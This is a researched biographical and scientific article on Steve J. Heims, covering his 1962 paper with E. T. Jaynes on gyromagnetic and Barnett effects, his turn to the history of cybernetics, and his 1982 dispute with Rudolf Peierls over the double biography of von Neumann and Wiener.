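# Steve J. Heims: from theoretical physicist to historian of cybernetics

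## Who Heims was and what the public record contains

Steve J. Heims, an American born in Germany in 1926, worked as a theoretical physicist until the end of the 1960s and then turned to the history of science. He is known for two books from MIT Press. *John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener* (1980) is a double biography that uses each man's life to shed light on the other's. *The Cybernetics Group* (1991) follows a circle of researchers who met between 1946 and 1953 to discuss cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

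Heims's change of career is interesting because he had once belonged to the world his books describe. He had taken a doctorate in physics, held physics posts at two universities and done research in statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of bulk matter from the statistics of its particles. Cybernetics borrowed from this branch of physics, most visibly the idea of entropy, a measure of disorder. The public record gives little evidence of how much Heims's criticism of science grew out of his experience as a physicist. It consists of one directory entry, two short author notes, some catalogue records, a published letter and an introduction he wrote for a reissue of one of Wiener's books.

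### Wiener, von Neumann and cybernetics

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was a child prodigy who joined the staff of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1919 and became its best-known mathematician. He had earned his Harvard doctorate at nineteen, according to the biographical notes in the 1989 edition of his *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), or at eighteen, according to the computer scientist John McCarthy's (1984) review of Heims's double biography. During the Second World War, Wiener developed a mathematical theory of prediction for anti-aircraft fire, where the gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. Afterwards he worked on problems in biology with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, and in 1948 he published *Cybernetics*, which gave the field its name.

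The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, which McCarthy explains as comparing the output of a process with a goal and using the difference to control the process. A thermostat does this with room temperature, and a person reaching for a glass does something similar with the position of the hand. Wiener proposed that engineers and biologists could study both cases with the same concepts. MIT Technology Review traces his fame to this comparison between living things and machines that gather information to adjust their own behaviour. It made him prominent enough for cover stories in *Time* magazine.

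Wiener was also a dissenter who refused to do any more work connected with the military after 1945. MIT Technology Review reports that his opposition to military influence on science estranged him from many colleagues. Some people hoped that a better understanding of human society would outweigh whatever cybernetics did to concentrate power, but in 1947 Wiener called this "a very slight hope". *The Human Use of Human Beings* presented the ideas of the 1948 book to general readers without the mathematics and said more about their social consequences.

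John von Neumann (1903–1957) came from Hungary and worked across an even wider range. McCarthy lists the contributions that Heims describes, including work on mathematical logic, the foundations of quantum mechanics, game theory (the mathematics of competition and conflict), the development of computers and the atomic bomb. Von Neumann also began a general theory of automata but completed only fragments, including a way to build reliable computers from unreliable parts and a theory of machines that reproduce themselves. His political views were opposed to Wiener's. Soviet expansion alarmed him, and he argued for a strong American military position that included the hydrogen bomb, to which he made technical contributions. The two men were nevertheless both interested in how computers relate to the brain, and in the late 1940s they met often and organised meetings together.

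Both attended the Macy conferences, the meetings on cybernetics that the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation sponsored. There were ten between 1946 and 1953, according to Claus Pias's edition of the conference papers, which includes *A Note by the Editors* (1952) by Mead, Teuber and von Foerster. The conferences' full heading was "Cybernetics. Circular, Causal, and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems". "Circular causal" describes a loop in which an effect acts back on its cause, as in feedback. The publisher's description of Heims's 1991 book names as participants, besides Wiener and von Neumann, the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, the logician Walter Pitts, the psychologists Kurt Lewin and Molly Harrower, the philosopher F. S. C. Northrop and the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie. The participants argued about insanity, vision,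 language, the brain as a digital machine and how to make wise decisions.

People disagree about how much came of this work. According to the publisher's description, ideas that became central to artificial intelligence and cognitive science emerged at the conferences. McCarthy, who helped found artificial intelligence as a field, thought Wiener's attempts at a cybernetic biology and sociology had produced few results of lasting value. He thought the more fruitful line came from the British logician Alan Turing, who proposed around 1950 that researchers study mental processes by programming computers to carry them out. Neither source is neutral about what the Macy group achieved, because the publisher was selling the book and McCarthy had a stake in the rival approach.

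### Dates, education and posts

The fullest record of Heims's life is a directory entry on Encyclopedia.com, *Heims, Steve J(oshua)*. It gives his year and country of birth and the following career.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1951–52 | Volunteer worker in Mexico, Friends' Service Committee |
| 1955–58 | Research scientist, National Advisory Commission for Aeronautics, Mountain View, California |
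| 1960–65 | Research fellow and assistant professor of physics, Brandeis University, Massachusetts |
| 1966–69 | Associate professor of physics, Wayne State University, Detroit |
| 1970–71 | Visiting professor of history and philosophy of science, Boston University |
| 1975–84 | Visiting member of faculty at the University of New Hampshire, Brandeis University, the University of Massachusetts at Boston, Lesley College and Worcester Polytechnic Institute |

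The Friends' Service Committee is presumably the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker relief organisation. "Commission" looks like a slip for "Committee". The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics was the federal research agency that NASA replaced in 1958, the year Heims's post there ended.

In the table, Heims's last physics appointment ends in 1969, and the next entry, a year later, is in the history and philosophy of science. The publisher's 1991 text is consistent with this, describing Heims as "once a research physicist" who had worked on the history of twentieth-century science "for the past two decades". Heims left physics as an associate professor, and every later appointment in the directory is a visiting one, so Heims was moving between short-term positions when the double biography came out in 1980. The directory does not record whether Heims gave up a permanent job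 at Wayne State or lost one, name the departments that employed Heims after 1975, or account for the years 1958–60 and 1971–75.

The source for the doctorate is the biographical notes in the 1989 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, for which Heims wrote the introduction. According to these notes, Heims received a doctorate in physics from Stanford University, did research in statistical mechanics, taught at several North American universities, and was then writing a book on social studies in the United States in the decade after the Second World War. This is evidently the book that MIT Press published two years later. The notes give no year for the degree, no thesis title and no supervisor, and the directory omits the degree. The Brandeis appointment suggests that Heims had the degree by about 1960, but this is a guess based on the usual order of an academic career. No record of the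 dissertation has been found, though Stanford's files would presumably supply the title and the year.

Edwin T. Jaynes, a physicist who applied information theory to statistical mechanics, may have supervised Heims's doctorate, though no source says so. Jaynes published a paper with an "S. Heims" in 1962. The *Bibliography* of his work on a Washington University website lists a 1957 Stanford Microwave Laboratory report by Jaynes, from when Heims was working a few miles away in Mountain View. The two could easily have met there as teacher and student, or equally as colleagues.

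Heims later lived in Gloucester, on the Massachusetts coast. He gave that address in a letter in The New York Review of Books of 13 May 1982, answering a critical review of the double biography. The directory gives the same town, and its list of his publications runs to 1993, so the entry dates from that year or later. It gives no date of death, but this shows only that the compilers knew of none, and such entries can go unrevised for decades. Web searches turn up no obituary. Better places to look would be *Contemporary Authors*, a reference series on writers, and library authority files, which standardize authors' names and often include dates of birth and death. Until one of these supplies a date, the correct form is "born 1926".

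The directory lists one more book, which bears on the years before 1951, a period the record doesn't otherwise cover. *Passages from Berlin* (1987), which Heims edited, collects recollections by former students and staff of the Goldschmidt Schule, a Jewish private school in Berlin. *1935 Opening of the first LGS*, a page on the life of the school's founder, Leonore Goldschmidt, describes how she opened its boarding house in May 1935. The month before, a city official had refused her permission and allowed her to teach only groups of five "non-aryan" children. She got around the limit by working with other teachers. The page dates Heims's collection to 1985 and calls it a private publication, but the directory and the catalogue of the Centrum Judaicum, a Jewish foundation in Berlin, both give 1987.

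According to the directory, Heims both edited and contributed to the volume. The contributors were former students and staff, and Heims was about nine years old in 1935, which suggests that Heims had been a pupil, but no source confirms this. No source records when Heims left Germany or where they went to school and university before Stanford.

### One author, several names

Heims published his histories as Steve J. Heims, and the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society uses that name in the heading of its *Book Review* (1983) of the 1980 volume. The J stands for Joshua. The directory lists him as "Steve J(oshua)", and Monoskop, an online archive of writing on media and the arts, lists the 1991 book under "Steve Joshua Heims". An online reading list, *Norbert Wiener (1894–1964)*, has "Stephen J. Heims", which is probably a mistake. *The Cybernetics Group* came out in paperback in 1993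 as *Constructing a Social Science for Postwar America*, with the old title as part of the subtitle, so a catalogue search can seem to show three histories when there are two.

The physics work is harder to link to Heims by name. Jaynes's bibliography lists only "Heims, S.", and physicists who cite the 1962 paper commonly write "S. P. Heims". The P does not match his middle name, Joshua, and none of the biographical sources explains it.

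Heims had undoubtedly been a physicist. The directory, the 1989 notes and the publisher's 1991 text all say so, although they are probably not independent sources, since authors usually supply these details themselves. Heims's own writing also supports it. The 1989 introduction discusses Wiener's view of life as a struggle against increasing entropy and revises it using later results from Ilya Prigogine's group in Belgium, which found that systems far from equilibrium can spontaneously form stable, orderly patterns. Those pages read like the work of someone who had kept up with the field, though an outsider could have written them.

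The main evidence that Steve J. Heims is the physicist who wrote with Jaynes is a shared connection to Brandeis. The US Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), which catalogues research reports for the government, lists Brandeis University as the research organisation for *Theory of Gyromagnetic Effects and Some Related Magnetic Phenomena*, the 1962 paper on how magnetisation and rotation affect each other. Jaynes had moved from Stanford to Washington University in St. Louis by then, so the Brandeis connection must have come from his co-author. The directory lists Steve J. Heims in physics at Brandeis from 1960 to 1965. If they were different people, Brandeis would have had two physicists called S. Heims in the same few years, both working close to statistical mechanics.

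The physicist and the historian are very unlikely to be different people, but the evidence is circumstantial. The directory lists only books among his publications, so no single document attributes both the 1962 paper and the histories to one author, and the stray P is unexplained. A Stanford dissertation record giving his full name, or a Brandeis staff list from the early 1960s, would probably settle the question.

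## The physics: the 1962 paper with E. T. Jaynes

Heims's main known work as a physicist is *Theory of Gyromagnetic Effects and Some Related Magnetic Phenomena*, a 23-page article written with Edwin T. Jaynes for the April 1962 issue of *Reviews of Modern Physics*. It offers a single theory of ordinary magnetisation, in which a magnetic field lines up the tiny magnets inside a material, and of gyromagnetic effects, which link a body's magnetisation to its rotation. Experimenters had been measuring these effects for almost half a century. G. G. Scott reviewed their work on the gyromagnetic ratio in the same volume, and *Gyromagnetic bifurcation in a levitated ferromagnetic particle* (2022) cites that review.

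### The Barnett and Einstein–de Haas effects

Angular momentum is the amount of rotation in a body, and it stays constant unless something outside twists the body. An electron carries a fixed amount of it, called spin, and acts as a small magnet aligned with its spin axis. The gyromagnetic ratio, written γ, is the strength of that magnet (the magnetic moment) divided by the electron's angular momentum.

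When an iron cylinder hanging from a wire is magnetised along its length, electron spins in the iron turn to point the same way, so together they gain angular momentum. Nothing outside has twisted the cylinder, so it has to turn the other way to keep the total at zero. Owen Richardson predicted this in 1908, and Albert Einstein and Wander Johannes de Haas confirmed it in 1915. Samuel Barnett had proposed the reverse effect in 1909, that a piece of iron should become slightly magnetic when it spins. He published his measurements in October 1915, a few months after Einstein and de Haas. According to Physics Today's *NMR experiments uncover the nuclear Barnett effect* (2019), these experiments were the first to measure the electron's gyromagnetic ratio.

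The Barnett effect is the less obvious of the two, but an energy argument explains it. *Nuclear Spin Relaxation within Interstellar Grains* gives the argument for atomic nuclei, following the physicist Edward Purcell, and it works equally well for electrons. Suppose half the spins point along the rotation axis and half against it. A spin that flips from "against" to "along" gains one unit of angular momentum (ħ, Planck's constant divided by 2π). The body loses the same amount and turns very slightly more slowly, so its rotational energy falls by ħω, where ω is the rotation rate in radians per second. Flips in this direction release energy and flips in the other direction require it, so after a while slightly more spins point along the axis than against it.

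Heat counteracts this by randomly reorienting the spins. Calculating how large an imbalance remains requires statistical mechanics, which was Jaynes's subject.

### Jaynes and the maximum entropy principle

As a graduate student, Jaynes came across Claude Shannon's work on information theory in the Princeton University library and was stunned by it, according to Holmes in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*. Shannon had derived a measure of the uncertainty in a set of probabilities, S = −Σ p ln p, which has the same form as the entropy of statistical mechanics. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes (1957) proposed treating statistical mechanics as a form of statistical inference rather than as a physical theory. According to his maximum entropy principle, when one knows only some averages, one should choose the set of probabilities that fits them and has the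 largest entropy, because any other choice would mean assuming something one doesn't know. The usual rules of statistical mechanics then follow immediately.

Jaynes explained the rule with an unfair die in his contribution to the 1962 Brandeis Lectures in Theoretical Physics. A fair die averages 3.5. Suppose a die has averaged 4.5 over many throws, and nothing else is known about it. Many sets of probabilities would give that average. The set with the largest entropy makes each number about 1.45 times as likely as the next lower one, from about 5% for a one to about 35% for a six. Probabilities that rise by a constant ratio follow an exponential, and the same exponential form appears when the known average is an energy.

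The Brandeis series was at Heims's own university, and Jaynes contributed to it in the year their paper came out. It is less clear how the two came to work together. In *Reminiscing about thesis work with E T Jaynes at Stanford* (2013), F. W. Cummings, who began a thesis under Jaynes around the end of 1957, names five other dissertation students from about 1958 to 1960, but not Heims. The list isn't meant to be complete and Heims may have finished earlier, so it is only weak evidence that Jaynes did not supervise him.

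Heims's name comes first on the 1962 paper, which is some evidence that he did a good share of the writing, although the order is also alphabetical. Jaynes's *Bibliography* lists eleven joint papers, and Jaynes's name comes first on only one, the 1963 paper with Cummings. Cummings explains that Jaynes wrote most of the words in that one.

Jaynes was an unusual co-author for a young physicist. According to his Physics Today obituary, *Edwin Thompson Jaynes*, mainstream journals commonly rejected his manuscripts. One rejected manuscript became his 1957 Stanford report, "How Does the Brain Do Plausible Reasoning?", which would have suited a Macy conference. There is no evidence that Heims read the report or that it led him towards cybernetics, but Jaynes was already working on a question that belonged to both physics and cybernetics.

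### From two averages to an equivalent magnetic field

Jaynes's principle gives a short, standard derivation of the Barnett effect, though it may not be the one in the 1962 paper. The abstract in the OSTI catalogue, apparently written by an indexer with the initials T.F.H., mentions a detailed theory of equilibrium but not entropy.

A body spinning freely keeps its energy H and its angular momentum J. Suppose an observer knows the average of each and nothing more. Let p_i be the probability that the body is in state i, which has energy E_i and angular momentum J_i about the rotation axis. The task is to make −Σ p_i ln p_i as large as possible while Σ p_i stays equal to 1 and the averages Σ p_i E_i and Σ p_i J_i keep their known values. The usual method, Lagrange multipliers, brings in one unknown constant for each of these conditions. At the maximum, a small change in any p_i makes no difference,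 which gives

−ln p_i − 1 − α − βE_i + λJ_i = 0.

The values of α, β and λ depend on the known averages. Solving for p_i makes it proportional to exp(−βE_i + λJ_i). If one writes λ as βω, this becomes exp[−β(E_i − ωJ_i)], or, for rotation about an axis in any direction,

exp[−β(H − ω·J)].

Here β is the inverse temperature, 1/kT, with k as Boltzmann's constant, just as it is for a body at rest. So far ω is only a name for λ/β. To see that it is the rotation rate, take a single particle of mass m at position r with momentum p. Its angular momentum is r × p, and some algebra gives

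p²/2m − ω·(r × p) = (p − mω × r)²/2m − ½m(ω × r)².

At any given position, the most probable momentum is the one that makes the first bracket on the right zero. A particle with that momentum moves at velocity ω × r, as a point on a rigid body does when the body turns at the rate ω. The last term is the centrifugal effect, which makes positions far from the axis more probable.

Buzzegoli (2022), in *Spin polarization induced by magnetic field and the relativistic Barnett effect*, derives the same exponential without this argument from information. Rotation shifts a particle's energy from H to H − ω·J, and the ordinary formula for thermal equilibrium then applies to the shifted energy. Barnett had used a third method, balancing the torques on the small magnets. The maximum entropy argument has the advantage of explaining why ω·J belongs in the formula: the body's angular momentum, like its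 energy, is conserved.

The link with magnetism takes one more step. J includes the spins, so each spin S contributes a term −ω·S. A magnetic field B contributes −γB·S, because the energy of a small magnet in a field is minus its moment times the field, and the moment is γS. Together they make

−γ(B + ω/γ)·S.

In equilibrium, rotation affects the spins just as an extra magnetic field of size ω/γ would. Anyone who knows how strongly a material responds to a field can work out how it responds to rotation. Fukushima, Pu and Qiu (2018), in *Eddy magnetization from the chiral Barnett effect*, give the result as M = (χ/γ)ω, where M is the magnetisation and χ is the susceptibility, the strength of the material's response to a field. The "unified theory" in the 1962 abstract presumably refers to an equivalence of this kind.

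### A body turning 100 times a second

The size of the equivalent field can be calculated from the rate at which spins precess. In a magnetic field, a spin's axis circles around the field's direction, as a tilted top's axis circles around the vertical, at a rate proportional to the field's strength. IEEE's *Gyromagnetism* gives the rate in a field of one tesla as about 28 billion turns a second for a free electron and 42.58 million for a proton. Dividing 100 turns a second by these figures gives the equivalent fields in tesla.

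| | Electron spins | Protons |
|---|---|---|
| Precession rate in one tesla | 28 GHz | 42.58 MHz |
| Equivalent field at 100 turns a second | 3.6 nanotesla | 2.3 microtesla |
| Fraction of the Earth's field (about 50 microtesla) | 1/14,000 | 1/21 |

An experimenter who wants to see the electron effect at this speed has to cancel the Earth's field to better than one part in 14,000.

The nuclear effect is much harder to detect than the electron effect, although the proton's larger equivalent field suggests the opposite. That field is larger only because a proton is a weaker magnet and needs a stronger field to line it up. The degree of alignment depends on ħω/kT, not on the strength of the magnet, so it is the same for independent electrons and protons. At room temperature and 100 turns a second, the spins along the axis outnumber those against it by about eight in every trillion. With the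 same alignment, each proton adds about 660 times less magnetism than an electron would. Barnett was also helped by the coupling between neighbouring electron spins in iron, which makes the response far larger than it would be for independent spins, whereas protons in water get no such enhancement.

### Nuclei, precession and rotating crystals

According to the abstract, the 1962 paper also considers gyromagnetic effects in nuclei and the alignment of nuclei by a magnetic field. It appeared sixteen years before the 1978 work by Purcell that later accounts of these nuclear effects sometimes start with. *Nuclear Spin Relaxation within Interstellar Grains*, for example, credits Purcell's work with noting that nuclei have their own Barnett effect.

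The paper also derives the quantum-mechanical Larmor equation for precession. For the average spin S in a field B, the equation is dS/dt = γS × B. In a frame rotating at angular velocity ω, it becomes dS/dt = γS × (B + ω/γ), so the extra field ω/γ affects the spins' motion as well as their equilibrium. *Quantum Theory of Large Systems of Non-Relativistic Matter* uses a theorem of this kind to explain both the Barnett and the Einstein–de Haas effects.

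Precession alone can't magnetise a body, though, because a precessing spin keeps the same angle to the field. The spins must also exchange energy and angular momentum with the rest of the body until they reach equilibrium. Soriano and Chudnovsky (2026), in *Barnett effect generated by a rotating electric field in a ferromagnetic film*, call this relaxation the essence of the Barnett effect. A full theory therefore needs to cover both the dynamics of the spins and their equilibrium, and the 1962 paper's abstract lists both.

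Its last topic is how nuclear spins change over time in a rotating crystal. The influence of neighbouring atoms on a nucleus depends on which way the crystal faces in the field. As the crystal turns, that influence keeps changing, and a formula for equilibrium can't describe this.

### The nuclear effect observed, and who cites the paper

Mohsen Arabgol and Tycho Sleator of New York University reported the first observation of the nuclear Barnett effect in 2019. They had originally been looking for a way to do magnetic resonance imaging without a large magnet. According to Physics Today, they spun a sample of water in a constant magnetic field and changed only the speed, so any change in the protons' magnetisation had to come from the rotation. They detected it by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which picks up the radio signal of precessing nuclei. Most NMR experiments measure the signal's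 frequency, but Arabgol and Sleator needed its intensity, which shows how many protons have lined up. They added copper sulfate to the water to adjust how fast the protons settled.

*Barnett effect as a new source of magnetic field in heavy-ion collisions* (2025) reports speeds of up to 13.5 kHz. For protons, the top speed corresponds to a field of about 0.3 millitesla, six times the Earth's, but gives an excess of only about one spin in a billion. The magnetisation grew with the speed, as the theory predicts.

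The frequency of the signal did not shift at any speed. Physics Today takes this as proof that rotation creates no real magnetic field inside the sample. *Spin and spin current* (2022), however, reports NMR measurements in which the frequency shifted in proportion to the speed, upwards for one direction of rotation and downwards for the other. In some of its experiments, the detecting coil turned as well as the sample. The Larmor equation suggests that both results can be right, because a coil that turns with the sample measures precession from the turning frame, where the extra term ω/γ appears, while a coil at rest does not.

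A solid would be the natural next test, but Arabgol thought a measurable result might be impossible because nuclei in solids settle too slowly and their signal fades too quickly. The rotating crystals of the 1962 paper therefore remain hard to test.

Researchers have meanwhile applied the Barnett effect to much more than spinning iron. In astronomy, *Magnetic Properties of Dust Grains, Effect of Precession and Radiative Torque Alignment* (2018) argues that the nuclear effect can significantly change how a wobbling grain of interstellar dust loses energy. Nuclear physicists apply the effect to the hot, fast-rotating matter that forms when heavy nuclei collide off-centre. *Barnett effect as a new source of magnetic field in heavy-ion collisions* calculates that the magnetism from this rotation can match the field from protons that fly past the collision, at least at low energies. The water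 experiment also motivated *Relativistic Barnett effect and Curie law* (2026), which works out the effect for a rotating gas of relativistic particles. In simulations of magnetic films, Soriano and Chudnovsky found that a short pulse of rotating electric field could twist the crystal lattice fast enough to reverse the film's magnetisation.

This work shows little sign of building on Heims and Jaynes. Physicists do cite the 1962 paper, but they seem to cite Barnett more often. Soriano and Chudnovsky cite Barnett's 1935 review but not the 1962 paper, and Fukushima and colleagues do the same. Physics Today's history of the nuclear effect doesn't mention Heims or Jaynes.

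Fukushima and colleagues also call Barnett's 1935 article, not the 1962 paper by Heims and Jaynes, "one of the most comprehensive reviews" of the subject's history. Barnett's article appeared in *Reviews of Modern Physics* and covers gyromagnetic effects in general.

### Another paper from Brandeis

Heims may have written one other physics paper, *Dynamic Gyromagnetic Effects*, which appeared in *Physica* in 1963. Its OSTI record lists Brandeis as the research organisation but names no author. Heims is the obvious candidate, since the subject, university and date all fit. Jaynes is unlikely to be an author, because his *Bibliography* doesn't list the paper. The attribution to Heims is a guess until someone checks the contents page of *Physica* volume 29.

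Whoever wrote it, the paper takes up what happens before a rotating body reaches equilibrium. It uses a theory by the Japanese physicist Ryogo Kubo, which relates a system's response to a small disturbance to its spontaneous fluctuations. According to the abstract, the time the effects take to develop shows how fast spin and orbital angular momentum relax relative to each other. (Orbital angular momentum comes from the electrons' motion around the nuclei.)

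In the abstract, Heims and Jaynes also predict that rotation could align nuclei indirectly in materials where nuclei and electrons interact strongly. They compare this with Rose–Gorter polarisation, a low-temperature method in which a magnetic field aligns the electrons, which in turn align the nuclei. They also note that rotation slightly shifts the resonance frequency. The recent NMR experiments appear to give conflicting results for this shift.

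No other physics publications by Heims are known. If the *Physica* paper is Heims's, the total is two, both from the early 1960s and both on gyromagnetic effects. That is few for someone who held university posts in physics until 1969, but catalogues of this period are incomplete, and work from Heims's years at the aeronautics laboratory may have stayed in internal reports.

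## Heims's own statements on leaving physics and turning to history

No first-hand statement of why Heims left physics has turned up. If Heims published one, it is probably in the preface to one of the two histories. A library record lists the 1991 book as open access at MIT Press. Heims's introductions to the 1989 edition of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* and to Wiener's *Invention* are also worth checking. Wiener wrote *Invention* in 1954 and abandoned it, and MIT Press published it in 1993.

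### Reasons and dates

The closest Heims comes to explaining his change of career is a letter in The New York Review of Books of 13 May 1982. He writes that very little literature connected a mathematician's or theoretical physicist's scientific style with social conditions, motivations and personal themes, and that filling this gap was "one of my motives for writing the book". This is a reason for writing the double biography, not for leaving physics. He also wrote the letter more than a decade after changing careers, while defending the book against a hostile review.

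Heims writes in the same letter that it is particularly important to understand what drives people who, like von Neumann, pushed the nuclear arms race forward, including those still doing so in 1982. Heims is referring to a small number of people with influence over weapons policy. Heims doesn't accuse physics as a whole of serving the military, or mention any military connection in their own research. Wiener had refused military work after 1945, and Heims may have left physics for a similar reason, but so far this is a guess.

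Robert Andersen calls Heims "a reconstructed physicist" in *Their contrasting selves on opposite sides*, his September 1981 review of the double biography for Physics Today. This is the best second-hand remark on the change. It seems to play on "unreconstructed", a word for someone who clings to old loyalties, so Andersen probably meant that Heims had given up the usual outlook of the profession. Andersen gives no date or reason for the change. He also describes postwar science as "a feverish enterprise of State and Industry", which sounds like a motive for leaving, but the words are his, not Heims's.

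Someone who left a physics department in 1969 might have disliked where its money came from, or might simply have had trouble finding another post. Federal money, much of it from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, had paid for the growth of American physics after 1945. Many academics came to object to this dependence during the Vietnam War, and in 1969 Congress barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct military purpose. Academic jobs in physics became scarce at about the same time.

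The directory's list of posts places Heims's change of job between Wayne State in 1969 and Boston University in 1970. Counting back two decades from the publisher's text for his 1991 book gives about 1971, but publishers round such figures. His interest in the history of science may well be older than the job change, because a university would be unlikely to offer a visiting professorship in the subject to a physicist who had shown no interest in it.

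### The first historical articles

Heims's earliest known historical publication is "Encounter of Behavioral Sciences with New Machine-Organism Analogies in the 1940s", which appeared in 1975 in the *Journal of the History of the Behavioral Sciences* (volume 11, pages 368–373). Machine–organism analogies compare living things with machines, for example by treating a nervous system as a circuit. "Gregory Bateson and the Mathematicians" followed in the same journal in 1977 (volume 13, pages 141–159). The mathematicians are presumably Wiener and von Neumann.

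Later citations credit both articles to Steve J. Heims, the name on the books, but the bylines in the journal still need checking. Heims probably also wrote about the psychologist Kurt Lewin for the journal in the 1970s, but that article's title and date are unconfirmed.

By 1975, five years before the double biography came out, Heims was already writing about the meeting of mathematicians with social scientists, the subject of *The Cybernetics Group*. Heims returned to it in 1985 with "An Encounter Between Neo-mechanists and the Human Sciences", a piece of about sixty pages in a volume on the history of cybernetics from the École Polytechnique in Paris. When *The Cybernetics Group* appeared in 1991, Heims had been working on its subject for at least sixteen years. This is easy to miss from the books alone, which give the impression that Heims began with two famous mathematicians and then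 widened the subject to the people around them.

Heims's first historical article was about the behavioural sciences, which is also a little surprising for a former physicist. If Heims had left physics mainly to criticise it, one might expect the early articles to be about physicists. This is weak evidence, since the double biography, which discusses nuclear weapons at length, must have been under way at around the same time. No publications are known between the 1963 *Physica* paper, if that is Heims's, and 1975.

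### The exchange with Rudolf Peierls

Rudolf Peierls, a German-born British physicist, worked out with Otto Frisch in 1940 that an atomic bomb was feasible, and later worked on the bomb at Los Alamos. He reviewed the double biography in The New York Review of Books on 18 February 1982, under the title "Odd Couple". Heims answered in a letter in the 13 May issue, which also carried Peierls's reply.

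Heims quotes Peierls's complaint about an "inclination to see connections" between von Neumann's abstract ideas and practical matters, and about a similar tendency with Wiener. Heims thinks the complaint rests on a tradition that treats ideas in mathematics and physics as unrelated to the lives of the people who have them, and he calls such a complete separation "artificial and naive".

Heims then says that most of the links in the book are more like those between the facets of a face in a Cubist painting than directly causal, and that Peierls had read a simpler determinism into the book than Heims intended. This makes the thesis more believable but also harder to test. If a historian claims that von Neumann's upbringing caused his politics, a critic can look for people with the same upbringing and different politics. If the historian claims only that the two belong to one picture, it is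 hard to say what would count against the claim, because almost any two facts about a person will look alike when described loosely enough.

Heims's best support comes from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos. In 1959 Oppenheimer argued that judgements of value, style and commitment enter into science, and that it matters how far they have influenced "not what has been found, but what has been looked for". On this view, values help determine which questions scientists ask, but the answers depend on the evidence. Peierls replied that he would not disagree, but objected that such connections are hard to find and that Heims had jumped to conclusions, some of them "superficial or plain wrong, and some unintelligible".

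The quarrel shifts from standards of evidence to science itself when Heims goes further than Oppenheimer. Heims writes that scientists usually have an unquestioned faith that knowledge gained by their accepted methods has "some kind of absolute character" as truth. He sees this tradition as only one of several sets of values within which people could do science, and as open to philosophical criticism. He denies that this amounts to opposing science, and points out that more than three chapters of the book are a fond account of Wiener's and von Neumann's mathematics for lay readers. Later in the letter, he recommends taking the study of science's social and value contexts as seriously as science itself.

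Peierls answered that denying there is truth in science is surely one way of opposing it, and that someone can do so while describing science at length. He is right that the three chapters prove little. But Heims had questioned whether scientific truth is absolute, not whether it exists, and Peierls himself says that scientists claim "a measure of truth, but never the whole truth", so the two are closer on this point than either admits. Heims invited the misreading, though, by putting "truth" in quotation marks and not explaining what the other possible sets of values would be.

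The publisher's text for Heims's 1991 book gives a stronger version of the idea, that society shapes both the conduct and the content of research. Peierls would have accepted this if "content" means the choice of topics, but surely not if it means the findings. Because the wording is the publisher's, it doesn't establish what Heims believed.

Heims also suspected Peierls of wanting to protect von Neumann's memory. Peierls denied this, saying he strongly opposed von Neumann's views on many questions. The book had printed, without credit, a snapshot Peierls had taken of quantum theorists. He cited it as an example of irrelevance because, he said, Oppenheimer, Pauli and Rabi had no obvious connection with von Neumann or Wiener. He was wrong about Oppenheimer, who was in charge of Los Alamos when von Neumann was a consultant there and, after the war, ran the Institute for Advanced Study, where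 von Neumann was a professor.

### The Budapest schools

One disputed passage concerns why so many outstanding scientists grew up in middle-class families in Budapest early in the twentieth century. Heims had concluded that the schools were not the primary cause because, by Peierls's account, many schools of the same type existed elsewhere. Peierls thought this missed the point, since what matters is the quality of a particular teacher or principal, not the type of school. Heims protested that Peierls had dropped the word "primarily". Peierls answered, correctly, that the word made no difference to his argument.

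Peierls's own explanation is limited, however. Von Neumann and the physicist Eugene Wigner attended the same Lutheran school, where László Rátz was a celebrated mathematics teacher. Leo Szilard and Edward Teller, two other physicists of the same generation, went to different schools in Budapest, so one gifted teacher can account for at most two of these people. Peierls could reply that several Budapest schools had gifted teachers, but that would leave unexplained why the city had so many, which is the kind of question about society that Heims wanted to ask.

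### Scarcity and the theory of games

In the other passage, Heims wrote that von Neumann's theory of economic behaviour rests "on the traditional assumption of scarcity of resources", and quoted Walter Weisskopf on two levels of meaning in the idea of scarcity. Peierls at first took Heims to be saying that resources are not scarce. After Heims's letter, Peierls reread the quotation but still could not see what the two levels were or why the theory needed one and not the other.

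The theory is game theory, which von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. Neither Heims nor Peierls spells out Weisskopf's distinction in the exchange, but the mathematics allows scarcity to mean either that people can't have everything and must choose, or, in a stronger sense, that the total is fixed, so one person's gain is another's loss.

Von Neumann's first major result in the field, the minimax theorem of 1928, concerns games of pure opposition, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. Let a_ij be the amount the first player wins when the first player makes move i and the second makes move j. The players choose their moves at random, with probabilities p_i and q_j. The theorem is that

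max_p min_q Σ p_i a_ij q_j = min_q max_p Σ p_i a_ij q_j.

The left side is the highest average the first player can guarantee against any opponent. The right side is the lowest average the second player can hold the first to. Because the two sides are equal, each player has a safe way to play, and neither can expect to do better against a careful opponent. Suppose two people each show a coin, and the first wins a penny if the faces match and loses a penny if they don't. Showing heads at random half the time guarantees an average of zero. The theorem holds whether the stakes are scarce goods or points in a parlour game.

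The 1944 book also covers games in which the total can change. Von Neumann and Morgenstern added an imaginary extra player who absorbs the difference, so they could use the mathematics of fixed-total games without assuming that the real players divide a fixed total. Peierls therefore had good reason to doubt that the theory depends on scarcity in the strong sense.

Heims has a better case about how people use the theory. In a hypothetical example, two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to arm, and the outcomes have the following invented scores, with A's first.

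| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A disarms | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm and get 2 when they could have had 3. Their combined score varies from 4 to 6, and an enforceable treaty would help both. Now suppose that A's strategists care only about being ahead, so they subtract B's score from A's. The result is 0 whenever both countries make the same choice. Mutual disarmament is then worth no more to A's strategists than an arms race, so they have no reason to want a treaty.

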